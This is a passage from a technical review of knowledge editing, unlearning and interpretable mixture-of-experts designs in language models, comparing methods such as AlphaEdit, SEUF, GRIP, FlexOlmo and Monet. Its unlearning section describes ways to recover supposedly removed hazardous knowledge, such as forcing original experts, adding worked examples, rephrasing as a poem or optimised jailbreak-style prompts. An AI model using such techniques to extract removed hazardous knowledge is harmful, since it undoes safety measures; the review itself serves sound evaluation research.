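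AlphaEdit works better than ROME over long sequences of edits. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, applied all of their ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B one after another and scored the model's free-form answers. ROME fell to zero on every measure, while AlphaEdit scored 69.5 for efficacy and 55.5 for generalisation. With AlphaEdit, the model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 14.3% to 8.4%, a drop of about two fifths. A simple alternative, which stores new facts as text and puts the relevant one into the prompt, beat AlphaEdit on all of these measures without changing any weights.

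These tests used dense models, and neither MoEEdit nor MoTE reports scores for freely generated answers. Their ZsRE results may be inflated too. Unedited Qwen3-30B-A3B already has an efficacy of 41.3 on ZsRE, but He and colleagues found that unedited models gave the new answer to fewer than 4% of ZsRE questions in free generation. The higher figure probably includes credit for single tokens that the model could guess from the rest of the answer.

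Models that reason in writing pose a further difficulty, because an edit that controls the first words of an answer may not last through a few sentences of reasoning. He and colleagues edited a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, so that it would name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model began with "Dagobert", then wrote "Wait, no" and settled on another name.

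A successful edit to a fact should also change what follows from it. For example, a model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should also say that it is in France. On questions of this general kind in the same test, AlphaEdit scored 8.6% and the text-retrieval method scored 46.4%. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli et al. (2026) generated multi-step questions from logical rules and likewise found that editing methods handle the edited fact better than the facts connected with it.

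*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation that depends on layers. Shi fine-tuned three dense models on new facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and tested them on questions that also required a second fact, such as who leads that country. The models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time and the second at least 86% of the time. Yet without written reasoning, they correctly answered only about 30% of the combined questions, compared with 51% to 54% when both facts came from their original training. A quarter to a half of their wrong answers were the new fact itself, such as "Japan" when the correct answer was a head of state.

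According to Shi, the second step starts using the intermediate answer in the early and middle layers, whereas fine-tuning mainly affects what the model computes near its output. Shi tested this by replacing the hidden state that should have represented the new country with the state the unedited model produces when it reads that country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. The second step already worked but was receiving the old country. Training that directly targets this hidden state raised accuracy on the combined questions to 62–71%.

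Other training can also help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports about 83% on multi-step questions for a Qwen3 model trained on such questions together with stories that set the new fact in context. This approach does not try to edit the fact where it is stored by making a small change to chosen weights.

Shi's account gives a reason to edit early layers regardless of where tracing finds the largest effect. AlphaEdit, which writes into early layers at the subject's name, was the only existing method in Shi's comparison that moved the intermediate answer towards the new country, and the more it did so, the better the edited model answered combined questions. If mixture-of-experts models work the same way, an edit to expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B could make the model say "Paris" but come too late for the model to infer "France".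 An edit in layers 3 to 7 would at least come early enough.

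## Removing knowledge from experts

An edit can make a model say the Space Needle is in Paris even if every expert that promotes "Seattle" still does so, because "Paris" only has to score higher on the tested prompts. Deletion is harder, because afterwards no paraphrase, translation, set of worked examples or change in routing should bring the fact back. When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off the experts they had linked to a question, GLM-4.5-Air could usually still answer it in at least one language, so this would have failed as a deletion.

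Researchers call this task unlearning. Ideally, the model would end up behaving as if it had never seen the unwanted text, but training a second model without that text is too expensive. Researchers instead train the existing model further on two collections, a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to protect, and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}},$$

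where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses only the first term and makes the forget set less probable. Another, RMU, pushes the model's hidden states on the forget set towards a random vector and holds those on the retain set in place.

The usual test of forgetting is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%. MMLU measures how much general knowledge remains.

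### How a model can appear to forget

In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four unlearning methods to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and found that the methods usually damaged general knowledge more than they did in two dense models. During gradient ascent, the routers also selected fewer and fewer of the experts they had originally used for the forget set.

Training changes an expert only through the tokens it receives, so once the router sends the forget set to other experts, the original ones stop changing and keep their knowledge. The training instead damages the replacements, which may have had nothing to do with the subject. Zhuang and colleagues call this "fake unlearning".

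In the clearest example, training only the routers lowered DeepSeek's score on the cybersecurity questions from 38.0% to 23.8% without changing any expert. Putting the old routers back would restore the original model. The method was also not selective, since DeepSeek's MMLU score fell from 55% to 33%.

Freezing the routers doesn't solve the problem, because changes to the experts can still cause a routing shift in later layers.

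### Training one expert or several

SEUF is a remedy that can be added to any of these unlearning methods. It has three steps:

1. Run a sample of the forget set through the model and average each expert's routing weight.
2. Pick the expert with the highest average in the whole model, and train only that expert and its router.
3. Add a penalty, the anchor loss, that pushes the router to keep selecting the chosen expert.

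The procedure trains 0.06% of the parameters in either model. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.9 / 59.8 | 38.0 / 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 / 33.9 | 24.6 / 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent with SEUF | 29.9 / 50.1 | 27.0 / 51.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 / 35.6 | 25.3 / 45.4 |
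| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 / 53.5 | 28.6 / 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 / 59.5 | 27.2 / 51.8 |

SEUF mainly protects general knowledge, while forgetting stays about the same or gets slightly worse. The last row weakens the idea that SEUF works by finding the expert that holds the knowledge. In DeepSeek, training a random expert lowered the WMDP score slightly more than training the chosen one. The choice of expert mattered more in Qwen and in a second test, on facts about famous people. But even in that second test, training a random expert cut the overlap between DeepSeek's answers and the right ones from 0.54 to 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the chosen expert. Damaging an expert can evidently remove most of a test score whether or not that expert held the knowledge.

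The anchor seems to contribute little. In a test on DeepSeek with the facts about famous people, forgetting was complete with or without the anchor, and MMLU was 54.9% with it and 54.4% without. Most of the benefit in that test must have come from training so few weights.

Zhuang and colleagues also conclude that training only one expert works best. When they applied gradient ascent to six experts in different layers of DeepSeek, the MMLU score fell to 25.7%, compared with 51.0% when they trained a single expert. But gradient ascent has no retain term, so nothing protected general knowledge as more experts changed.

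Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method that does have one. They point out that the retain set protects an expert only when the router sends it some of that text. The gradient that training applies to expert $n$ is

$$-p^f_n\,\bar g^f_n + \lambda\, p^r_n\,\bar g^r_n,$$

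where $p^f_n$ and $p^r_n$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert, and $\bar g^f_n$ and $\bar g^r_n$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert runs on 30% of the forget tokens but only 3% of the retain tokens. If the average gradients are equally large and $\lambda$ is 1, the pressure to forget is ten times as strong as the protection. Raising $\lambda$ would help this expert but hold back others that the retain set already covers well.

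TRACE trains every expert that runs unusually often on the forget set, and gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that reach those experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, it lowered average accuracy on the cybersecurity and biology questions from 53.9% to 27.1%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 59.5% to 58.2%. SEUF lowered accuracy on those questions to 26.1%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 49.2%. Most of TRACE's advantage came from its choice of experts, since MMLU accuracy was already 57.3% without the extra weighting.

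Xie and colleagues also removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its score on questions about the books fell from 45.8 to 10.7. They report a measure of privacy leakage too, but this can't show whether the model still knows the books, because the unedited model already scores zero, the ideal value.

### Trying to get the knowledge back

A low score shows only that the model doesn't give the answer under its new routing. Zhuang and colleagues attacked their unlearned DeepSeek with 400 prompts optimised to make it begin "Sure, here is the answer:". The score on the deleted facts stayed at 0.01. But the prompts were optimised to produce that opening phrase, not a correct answer, so the attack was a weak test of whether the facts remained.

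*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the routing explanation more directly with expert forcing, which records the experts the original model selected for a question and makes the unlearned model use them. If unlearning only sent the question to different experts, some correct answers should return. The test included only questions for which the selected experts had changed.

They also proposed GRIP, a way to prevent the diversion by restricting changes to the expert embeddings with a null-space projection like the one used in editing. If retained text selects an expert, that expert's score for the text must stay the same. Otherwise, the score may change as long as the expert does not enter the routed set. The experts themselves can still change. A version that needs less compute runs unlearning without restrictions and then recalculates the routers so that retained text gets its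 old scores back.

The next table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after RMU. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that need no access to the model's internals. One puts five worked examples before the question, and the other rephrases the question as a poem.

| Method | Normal use | Original experts forced | Five examples | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
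| RMU alone | 26 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| RMU with GRIP | 24 | 27 | 28 | 29 |

After ordinary unlearning, forcing the model to use its original experts raised accuracy by 11 points. This figure is the difference between two accuracies, although the paper describes it as recovering 11% of the forgotten questions. If the original model had scored 60%, for example, 11 points would be about a third of what unlearning had appeared to remove. Giving the model five worked examples recovered about as much, so a user could reach the hidden knowledge without controlling the router.

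Zhu and colleagues then tested the two differences between GRIP and SEUF separately. Under forcing, accuracy rose by 7 points when they used the strict router constraint but trained only one expert, and by the same amount when they trained all the experts with a softer penalty on the routers. It rose by only 3 points when they combined the strict constraint with training all the experts. These results fit the evidence of redundancy from ablation.

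The 3-point result is good evidence against one shortcut, but it does not prove that the knowledge is gone. GRIP protects the routing of retained text, and the paper reports routing stability only for that text, so questions about the deleted subject may still go to different experts. Forcing also gives the old experts hidden states that unlearning has altered, so they could fail even if their weights still hold the answer. Copying the unlearned experts back into the original model would test this, because the rest of the model would supply the usual input. Another check would be to retrain the unlearned model on a few of the deleted facts and see whether the others return.

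### Deciding in advance where data goes

All these methods start with a model whose knowledge is already spread among its experts. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) instead decided before training which weights each dataset could change. They wanted organisations to be able to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and to withdraw later.

FlexOlmo starts from a dense model with seven billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. A data owner copies the feed-forward block in each of its 32 layers, so every layer has two experts, the original public one and the copy. The owner trains the copies on private data and keeps the public experts and attention frozen. Because separately trained experts share these frozen parts during training, they learn to work with the same model. The full version uses seven datasets, including news, mathematics,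 program code and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private collections. Each layer has eight experts and uses four per token.

The router needs an embedding for every expert, but nobody can train it on all the private datasets together. Shi and colleagues therefore build it in parts:

1. They convert 1,000 documents from a dataset into vectors with a separate text-embedding model, and use the average as the starting embedding for that dataset's expert.
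2. The owner adjusts this embedding while training the expert. The public expert's embedding stays fixed.
3. When the experts are combined, their embeddings simply become the rows of one router. Each private expert also gets a negative bias, so it needs a clear lead over the public expert.

The bias compensates for a gap in training. The news expert learned when to score higher than the public expert, but it was never trained against the Reddit expert.

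In a smaller version with four datasets, the average benchmark score was 46.7. It fell to 45.8 without the bias, and to 44.4 when the embeddings also started from random values. Training the experts without the frozen public expert lowered it to 38.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the combined datasets scored 51.5 with twice the computation, and 46.3 with the same computation and half the data. Keeping the datasets apart therefore lowers the score modestly.

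### What leaves with an expert

Deleting a dataset's expert from every layer, along with the matching embeddings, withdraws that dataset from FlexOlmo. Shi and colleagues removed the news experts and found that the model became worse at writing news, while its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. In the news test, the model continues an article and another language model judges the quality, coherence and clarity of the result. The test therefore measures how well the model writes news, not whether it still knows what the articles reported. The public model alone scored 76.0 on this test, against 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, so removing the news experts was unlikely to lower the score much.

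The stronger argument for removal is how the model is built. The public experts, the attention layers and the other owners' experts were never trained on the news collection, so removing the news experts leaves no weights trained on it. This is a much better guarantee than a low test score after unlearning, but it has three limits.

An optional final step improves the router. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private ones, and Shi and colleagues then tune all the router's embeddings together on those documents. Because the embeddings are tuned together, those that remain can carry a slight influence from a dataset that is later removed. Repeating the step without that dataset would remove the influence. Skipping the step would also avoid it, but doing so lowered the full model's average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

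The guarantee also covers datasets rather than individual facts. Even if no article appears in two collections, the public web text and the Reddit posts may both mention that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Removing the news experts would not remove what the model learned from those sources. The overlap would not be visible in the router's log. Mathematical text tends to go to the mathematics expert, but the model also frequently uses the public expert on text from every domain.

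Finally, deleting an expert does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded. To test how much training text can be extracted from such weights, Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation almost matched the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a dense model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on that data.

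The guarantee depends on the frozen parts, but later work has unfrozen some of them. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers does not work for post-training, the stage that teaches a model skills such as using software tools. Training an expert for tool use raised the score from 19.6 to only 20.3 with the shared layers frozen, but to 46.4 with them unfrozen. The method then averages the changed shared layers across all the experts. Removing an expert from such a model would leave traces of its data in the shared layers, unless someone recalculated the average without that expert.

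### Assigned and emergent groups

FlexOlmo requires people to sort the data first. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) automates this step by grouping training text with similar meaning. It then divides the model's parameters into separate blocks, so that information from different examples is less entangled and easier to remove.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) let the groups form during training. Their router averages its probabilities over a whole document to pick a pool of experts, then routes every token in the document to experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, the same experts repeatedly train on related material. The size of the pool varies at random so that the model doesn't depend on one size. Load balancing across many documents keeps all the experts in use.

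They used this method to train EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and also trained a standard model for comparison. When they kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 point in EMO and about 10 in the standard model. With 12.5% of the experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. When they grouped tokens by routing, EMO's clusters included subjects such as health and US politics, while the standard model's were mostly grammatical categories such as prepositions.

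These results show that a small group of EMO's experts is sufficient for a subject, but removing the group would delete the subject's knowledge only if the group were also necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest disabling groups that hold risky knowledge, but leave this to future work. Attention and one shared expert in each layer also trained on every document, so removing a group cannot give the guarantee that FlexOlmo's frozen parts provide. A travel guide and a news report about Seattle could each teach the model where the Space Needle stands, but they might use different pools of experts, so removing one pool might leave the fact in the other.

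## Models built to make experts readable and editable

Developers trained most of the models discussed so far to predict text well, so any order among their experts is a by-product. FlexOlmo and EMO showed that a different training procedure can make groups of experts easier to separate. Other researchers have redesigned the experts and the router so that a person can tell what an expert does from its weights. Their designs change how the router compares a token with an expert, how large an expert is, or how many of its neurons are active at once.

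### Experts with a single neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a small language model with eight layers and 1,024 experts in each. Every expert has just one neuron, which makes it a single key-value pair:

$$E_i(x) = f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each expert reads the hidden state along one direction, $k_i$, and writes along another, $v_i$. The input affects only how much of $v_i$ the expert adds. The router chooses experts by projecting the hidden state into 64 dimensions and comparing the result with the expert embeddings by cosine similarity. Twelve experts run on each token in each layer, either all at once or in three rounds of four.

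Since an expert always writes along the same direction, researchers can tell what it promotes without running the model. Ternovtsii and Bilak multiplied each expert's output vector by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores, then looked at the ten words with the highest scores. They sorted all 8,192 experts by hand. One expert in layer 7 promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another in layer 5 promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

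| Kind of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear specialist, with all ten words in one category | about 15% |
| Reads one concept and writes another, such as verb stems and suffixes | 8% |
| Absorbs very common words and stray symbols | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

The design guarantees only that each expert has one output direction, which is not enough to make the experts "monosemantic by construction", as the paper calls them. One direction can promote several unrelated kinds of word, and by this count most of the experts' directions do.

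The expert for European capitals also shows the limits of an expert this small. It raises the scores of London, Paris, Berlin and Rome together, in the same proportions for every input, so it can help the model name a capital but can't make it choose Paris for France and Berlin for Germany. Something else, such as attention or a combination of other experts, has to make that choice. Even a perfectly readable expert of this kind may therefore hold only part of a fact.

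### Switching off and rewriting a readable expert

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether the word lists describe what the experts do by blocking the router from selecting certain experts. Blocking one geographic expert in layer 4 lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2% on prompts about places, and blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control because a random expert has only about a 1% chance of being among the twelve that run on a token.

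Two other experts had clear labels, one for numbers and one for linking words such as "moreover", but blocking either hardly changed the output because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. An expert's word list shows which words it would produce if it ran, but not whether the router will select it.

The closest they came to an edit was replacing the geographic expert's output vector. This cut the probability of geographic words by 45.8% on prompts about places and left control prompts unchanged. It meets premise 5 on a small scale, since changing one expert changed one kind of output and nothing else that they measured. However, the router probably didn't select this expert on the control prompts, in which case the edit could not have affected them. A harder test would use prompts for which the router selects the expert but which call for something other than a place name.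 The edit also only made a category of words less likely, whereas an edit to the Space Needle's location would have to make the model give a particular new answer.

They could also make words from a category more likely by moving a token's position in the 64-dimensional space closer to an expert's embedding. With an expert for time words, the combined probability of those words rose from 0.17 to 0.49. Over 44 prompts, some unrelated to time ("The recipe calls for"), the median rise was 321%, though large percentages are easy to reach when the starting probability is low. Probabilities rose less for other categories, by 20% for military words, 19% for legal words and 3% for words about family and teams.

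Steering towards two experts at once worked only if they were in different layers. Adding a geographic expert in the same layer reduced the time expert's effect from 567% to 41%, while adding a second expert three layers away reduced it only to 513%. Moving a token's position changes its similarity to every expert in the layer, so two such changes interfere even if the experts are unrelated.

These results come from models with 76 to 84 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models were trained only on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for about 14 passes. All the interventions concerned categories of words, and none tested whether the model could recall a fact.

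### What cosine routing adds

Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated the interventions on a version of the model with an ordinary dot-product router, which they call linear. Steering also worked in this model, raising the probability of geographic words by up to 293%, compared with 107% for time words in the cosine model. Control therefore does not depend on cosine routing, though the figures don't show which router gives more control because the word categories differ. The linear model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 32.76 against 33.93 for the better of the two cosine models.

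They conclude that the advantage of cosine routing is legibility. In the linear model, they had to run prompts from a category and see which experts responded, but in the cosine model they could look up an expert by its position. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the word lists come from the experts' output vectors, which don't depend on the router. A linear router has embeddings too, and they can be compared with a hidden state, though their lengths also affect which experts the router chooses.

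The same two researchers had already compared the routers more carefully in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They trained four-layer models with 256 larger experts per layer and varied the router and the training schedule. Some models started with one expert per token and others with two, and all later moved to four. To measure how coherent an expert was, they took its 20 most characteristic tokens and used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar those tokens were. The figures are averages over three training runs.

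| Router | Start | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One expert | 12.45 | 0.361 |
| Cosine | One expert | 12.57 | 0.362 |
| Linear | Two experts | 12.57 | 0.325 |
| Cosine | Two experts | 12.52 | 0.326 |

Coherence changes with the schedule but is practically the same for both routers, which is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that the training recipe, not the type of routing, drives specialisation. The schedule plausibly matters because an expert that has to handle tokens alone at first must become useful by itself. The recipe also includes a penalty that keeps each expert's share of the routing between a floor and a ceiling. Together with other changes, this penalty cut the share of experts that never ran from about 30% to at most 6%.

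Three language models also rated every working expert in a pair of one-expert-start models, from 1 to 10, on how well its most characteristic tokens belonged together. Experts in the model with the cosine router scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, which could be chance. This confirms that the router matters little, but it doesn't test the schedule, because both models had the same one. The only evidence for the schedule's effect is therefore an automatic score, and a closely related automatic score hardly correlated with the language models' ratings.

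The judges classed 44% to 54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, and only 18% to 37% as specialists in a topic. The proportions were similar for both routers. An expert for suffixes may be coherent and still not help someone locate a fact about the Space Needle.

A visible similarity score does not always explain the router's choice. In "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews", a cosine router sent "December" to an expert for the names of months, but it sent "positive" to an expert whose characteristic tokens were "is", "Bell" and "Mah". A reader can tell from the score that "positive" lay close to that expert's embedding, but not what the two have in common.

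### Finding one expert among a million

If the type of embedding matters so little, the size and number of experts might matter more. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models with sparser routing. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that, in image models, layers with more experts had more monosemantic experts, meaning those whose removal hurt accuracy on a single class of images. The effect is less striking in language models. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) converts dense layers of GPT-2 and another small model into many experts and describes "moderate specialism" in things such as months, abbreviations and online games.

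Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, took the idea close to its limit. His PEER layer has 1,048,576 experts, and each of them is a single neuron. An ordinary router would have to compare every token with more than a million embeddings, which would cost far more than running the selected experts. PEER avoids this with a method called product keys:

1. Arrange the experts in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and learn one short vector for each row and each column. An expert's embedding is its row vector followed by its column vector.
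2. Project the token's hidden state into a query and cut the query in half. Score the first half against all the row vectors and the second half against all the column vectors.
3. Keep the $k$ best rows and the $k$ best columns. They cross at $k^2$ experts.
4. Add the row score and the column score of each of these experts, and keep the $k$ experts with the highest sums.

Suppose that three rows score 3, 2 and 0, that three columns score 4, 1 and 0, and that $k$ is 2. The two best rows and two best columns cross at four experts, whose summed scores are 7, 4, 6 and 3, so the layer runs the experts with 7 and 6. It never computes sums for the other five experts.

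The shortcut always finds the top $k$ experts. If an expert's row is not among the $k$ best, $k$ other experts in the same column have better rows and so higher sums, which means the expert can't be in the top $k$. The same holds for columns. With $N$ experts and queries of length $d$, the shortcut takes about $(\sqrt{N} + k^2)\,d$ multiplications instead of about $Nd$. For a million experts and a $k$ of 16, that is roughly 800 times fewer. PEER makes eight such lookups for each token, each with its own query, and adds up the results, so it runs 128 of its more than a million neurons.

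He put one PEER layer in the middle of each test model and compared it with other designs trained with the same amount of computation. At the larger of two training budgets, perplexity on web text was 16.45 with PEER, 17.12 with 128 large experts and 18.31 with an ordinary dense block. The PEER model used practically all of its experts at least occasionally. PEER was designed for efficiency, and these tests did not measure whether a person could understand the experts.

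With product keys, all 1,024 experts in a row share that row's vector, so raising one expert's score also changes its neighbours' scores. An editor can change one expert's output, but can't change when that expert runs without also changing when about two thousand others run.

### Monet and the removal of whole subjects

A million separate experts need a great deal of memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, calculate that giving every layer of a model with 1.3 billion active parameters a PEER layer would add 103 billion parameters. Their alternative, which they presented at ICLR, assembles experts from interchangeable halves. In one version, each layer stores 512 input halves $U_i$ and 512 output halves $V_j$, and every pairing counts as an expert:

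$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, f(U_i x),$$

leaving out some constants. This gives 262,144 experts per layer, while the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. A second version, which performed better, splits each expert lengthwise.

The sharing that produces this saving also makes it harder to edit one expert alone. Each half belongs to 512 experts, so rewriting $V_j$ to correct one of them changes the other 511 as well. Monet can block a single pairing, but the weights stay in the model and are still used in other pairings. Removing an expert from Monet is therefore a much weaker form of deletion than removing one from FlexOlmo, which takes the expert's weights out of the model.

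Some experts look very specific. One responds to the names of US states, and another to chemical formulas. Two experts respond to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how well explanations of their experts work.

They did measure the effect of removing experts. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they assigned an expert to one of 14 subjects if the router favoured it at least twice as much in that subject as in any other. Each subject had 2.2% of the experts on average. Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject's MMLU questions by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with an average of 2.7. Accuracy in other subjects usually changed by a point or less. No expert in OLMoE met the same criterion.

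This model scores only about 35% on MMLU, and guessing scores 25%, so a drop of 2.7 points means the removal took away between a quarter and a third of what the model could do beyond guessing. The model still kept much of its ability in each subject. The figures for small subjects are unreliable. Engineering has 145 questions, so its drop of 4.1 points amounts to six answers.

The effects were larger in a version of Monet that Park and colleagues trained on code. They removed the experts for one programming language at a time and measured the drop, in percentage points, in the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests.

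| Language removed | Experts removed | Drop in that language | Average drop in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 30.6 | 1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 26.6 | 1.1 |
| Java | 81,945 | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

This is a far cleaner separation than ablation has produced in ordinary models. JavaScript lost the most experts and suffered least, so the number of experts removed does not by itself explain the result. But the model may have lost something narrower than knowledge of programming. In one example, a model without its Python experts was given a Python function to complete that returns the length of a string, and it wrote the main function of a C program instead. In another, it wrote commands for starting a web server. These answers fail the tests because they are not Python, so the tests do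 not show whether the model could still solve the problem in another language.

The scores also don't show whether worked examples in the prompt would restore the lost skill, as they partly did after ordinary unlearning in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In October 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* described a design that trains hazardous knowledge into extra experts, which a developer can delete before releasing the model. Its results on the base model combine this deletion with a light round of the unlearning method RMU, which suggests that deleting experts may not be enough.

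Monet performs slightly worse than ordinary dense models at the sizes tested. Park and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The better version of Monet scored 47.8, against 48.4 for a dense model of about 1.3 billion parameters, and 51.1 against 52.0 at about four billion. The version with interchangeable input and output halves scored 46.3 and 50.3 at the two sizes.

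All of these removals targeted a subject, a language or a tendency, such as writing toxic text. Park and colleagues note that they tested only the removal of knowledge, so we don't yet know whether anyone could correct a single fact in Monet.

### Fewer active neurons inside each expert

Very small experts did badly in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which compared small models trained on written records of chess games, all with the same number of active parameters. Chess is useful here because the board position is known after every move, so there is a right answer to what a neuron should represent. The comparison used two measures. Coverage is how well the best single neuron predicts each property of the board, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction is how well the neurons together recover the board.

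| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet (two versions) | 0.283 and 0.312 | 0.482 and 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of eight experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with sparser neurons | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| The same with a sparsity-based router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE-X, with both changes | 0.428 | 0.840 |

PEER and Monet scored below even the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys are the cause, because sharing row and column scores prevents experts from working independently. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since PEER and Monet also have far smaller experts than the others, and a design that suits text may not suit chess.

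MoE-X is based on the idea that neurons are easier to interpret in a layer that has many of them but activates few at a time, because such a layer should have less superposition. A mixture-of-experts layer already leaves most of its neurons inactive, but nearly every neuron inside the selected experts is usually active. MoE-X uses a function that turns negative values into exact zeros, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

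The second change is that MoE-X's router selects experts using their own weights rather than separate expert embeddings. For each token, it uses simple statistics of those weights to estimate how many neurons would be active in each expert, and selects the experts with the fewest. Changing an expert's input weights would therefore also change when it runs.

In the table, sparser neurons raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, while the new router by itself raised it only to 0.740. Neither change affected coverage much, and almost all of the coverage gain over the dense model came from using experts. Sparser neurons do not help in every setting, since they lowered both scores in the dense model.

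On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model write labels for 1,000 random neurons and then use the labels to predict which passages activate each neuron. The labels worked about as well for the small MoE-X as for the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and better for a larger MoE-X. MoE-X also modeled web text about as well as an ordinary mixture of experts. The small version's perplexity was worse, at 19.42 against 18.36, and the larger version's was slightly better, at 14.78 against 15.43.

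MoE-X, however, makes its neurons readable rather than its experts. Its eight experts per layer are as broad as Mixtral's. Someone editing a fact in MoE-X would have a better description of which weights to change, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether such an edit would work.

Experts that are readable individually may also carry other meanings in combination. *Interpretable by Construction*, an undated progress report on a successor to PEER and Monet, describes pools of tiny experts that sort themselves by domain, such as code, biomedical text or academic citations. Its author says that individual experts are not yet monosemantic. A reader of the report also pointed out that if one expert alone means "dog" and another alone means "cat", the two together could mean "bird". Each expert's label would then fit most texts but miss the combined meaning. The author proposes to check whether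 pairs of experts that often run together carry more distinct meanings than their separate activity would predict.

The models in that project have fewer than one billion parameters, and each trained for less than a day. Monet is larger, at up to 4.1 billion parameters, but it trained on only about a fiftieth as many tokens as OLMoE. These experiments are too small to show whether experts would stay readable in a model that has to store as many facts as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

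### Looking up single memory slots

A memory layer uses the same product-key lookup as PEER but drops the neuron. Each slot holds a fixed vector $v_i$, and the layer adds up the vectors of the selected slots:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, v_i.$$

The input determines which slots the layer uses and their weights, but it can't otherwise change what a slot contributes, so the layer is less flexible. In He's comparison, a memory layer with over a million slots, 256 of them selected per token, reached a perplexity of 17.36, better than the dense model's 18.31 but worse than PEER's 16.45.

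This simplicity is useful for editing because the effect of a change is easy to calculate. Suppose the layer selects four slots for the Space Needle, each with a weight of 0.25, and an edit must move the layer's output by 1 in some direction. The smallest such edit moves each slot by 1 in that direction. If another text also gives its selected slots weights of 0.25, the effect on that text depends only on how many of the four edited slots it uses.

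| Slots shared with the edited fact | Share of the edit that the text receives |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 |

Sparse memory fine-tuning, a method from 2025, uses this by updating only the slots that are specific to the new fact. If one of the four slots is also used for much ordinary text, the method does not update it, and the other three must each move by 1.33 to compensate. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, including those that all other facts rely on.

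Generalisation and specificity still conflict even when slots are very specific. An edit leaves facts about the Eiffel Tower unchanged if the two landmarks share no slots, but it carries over to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase uses many of the same slots as the original. The method therefore still relies on premise 4, with slots in place of experts.

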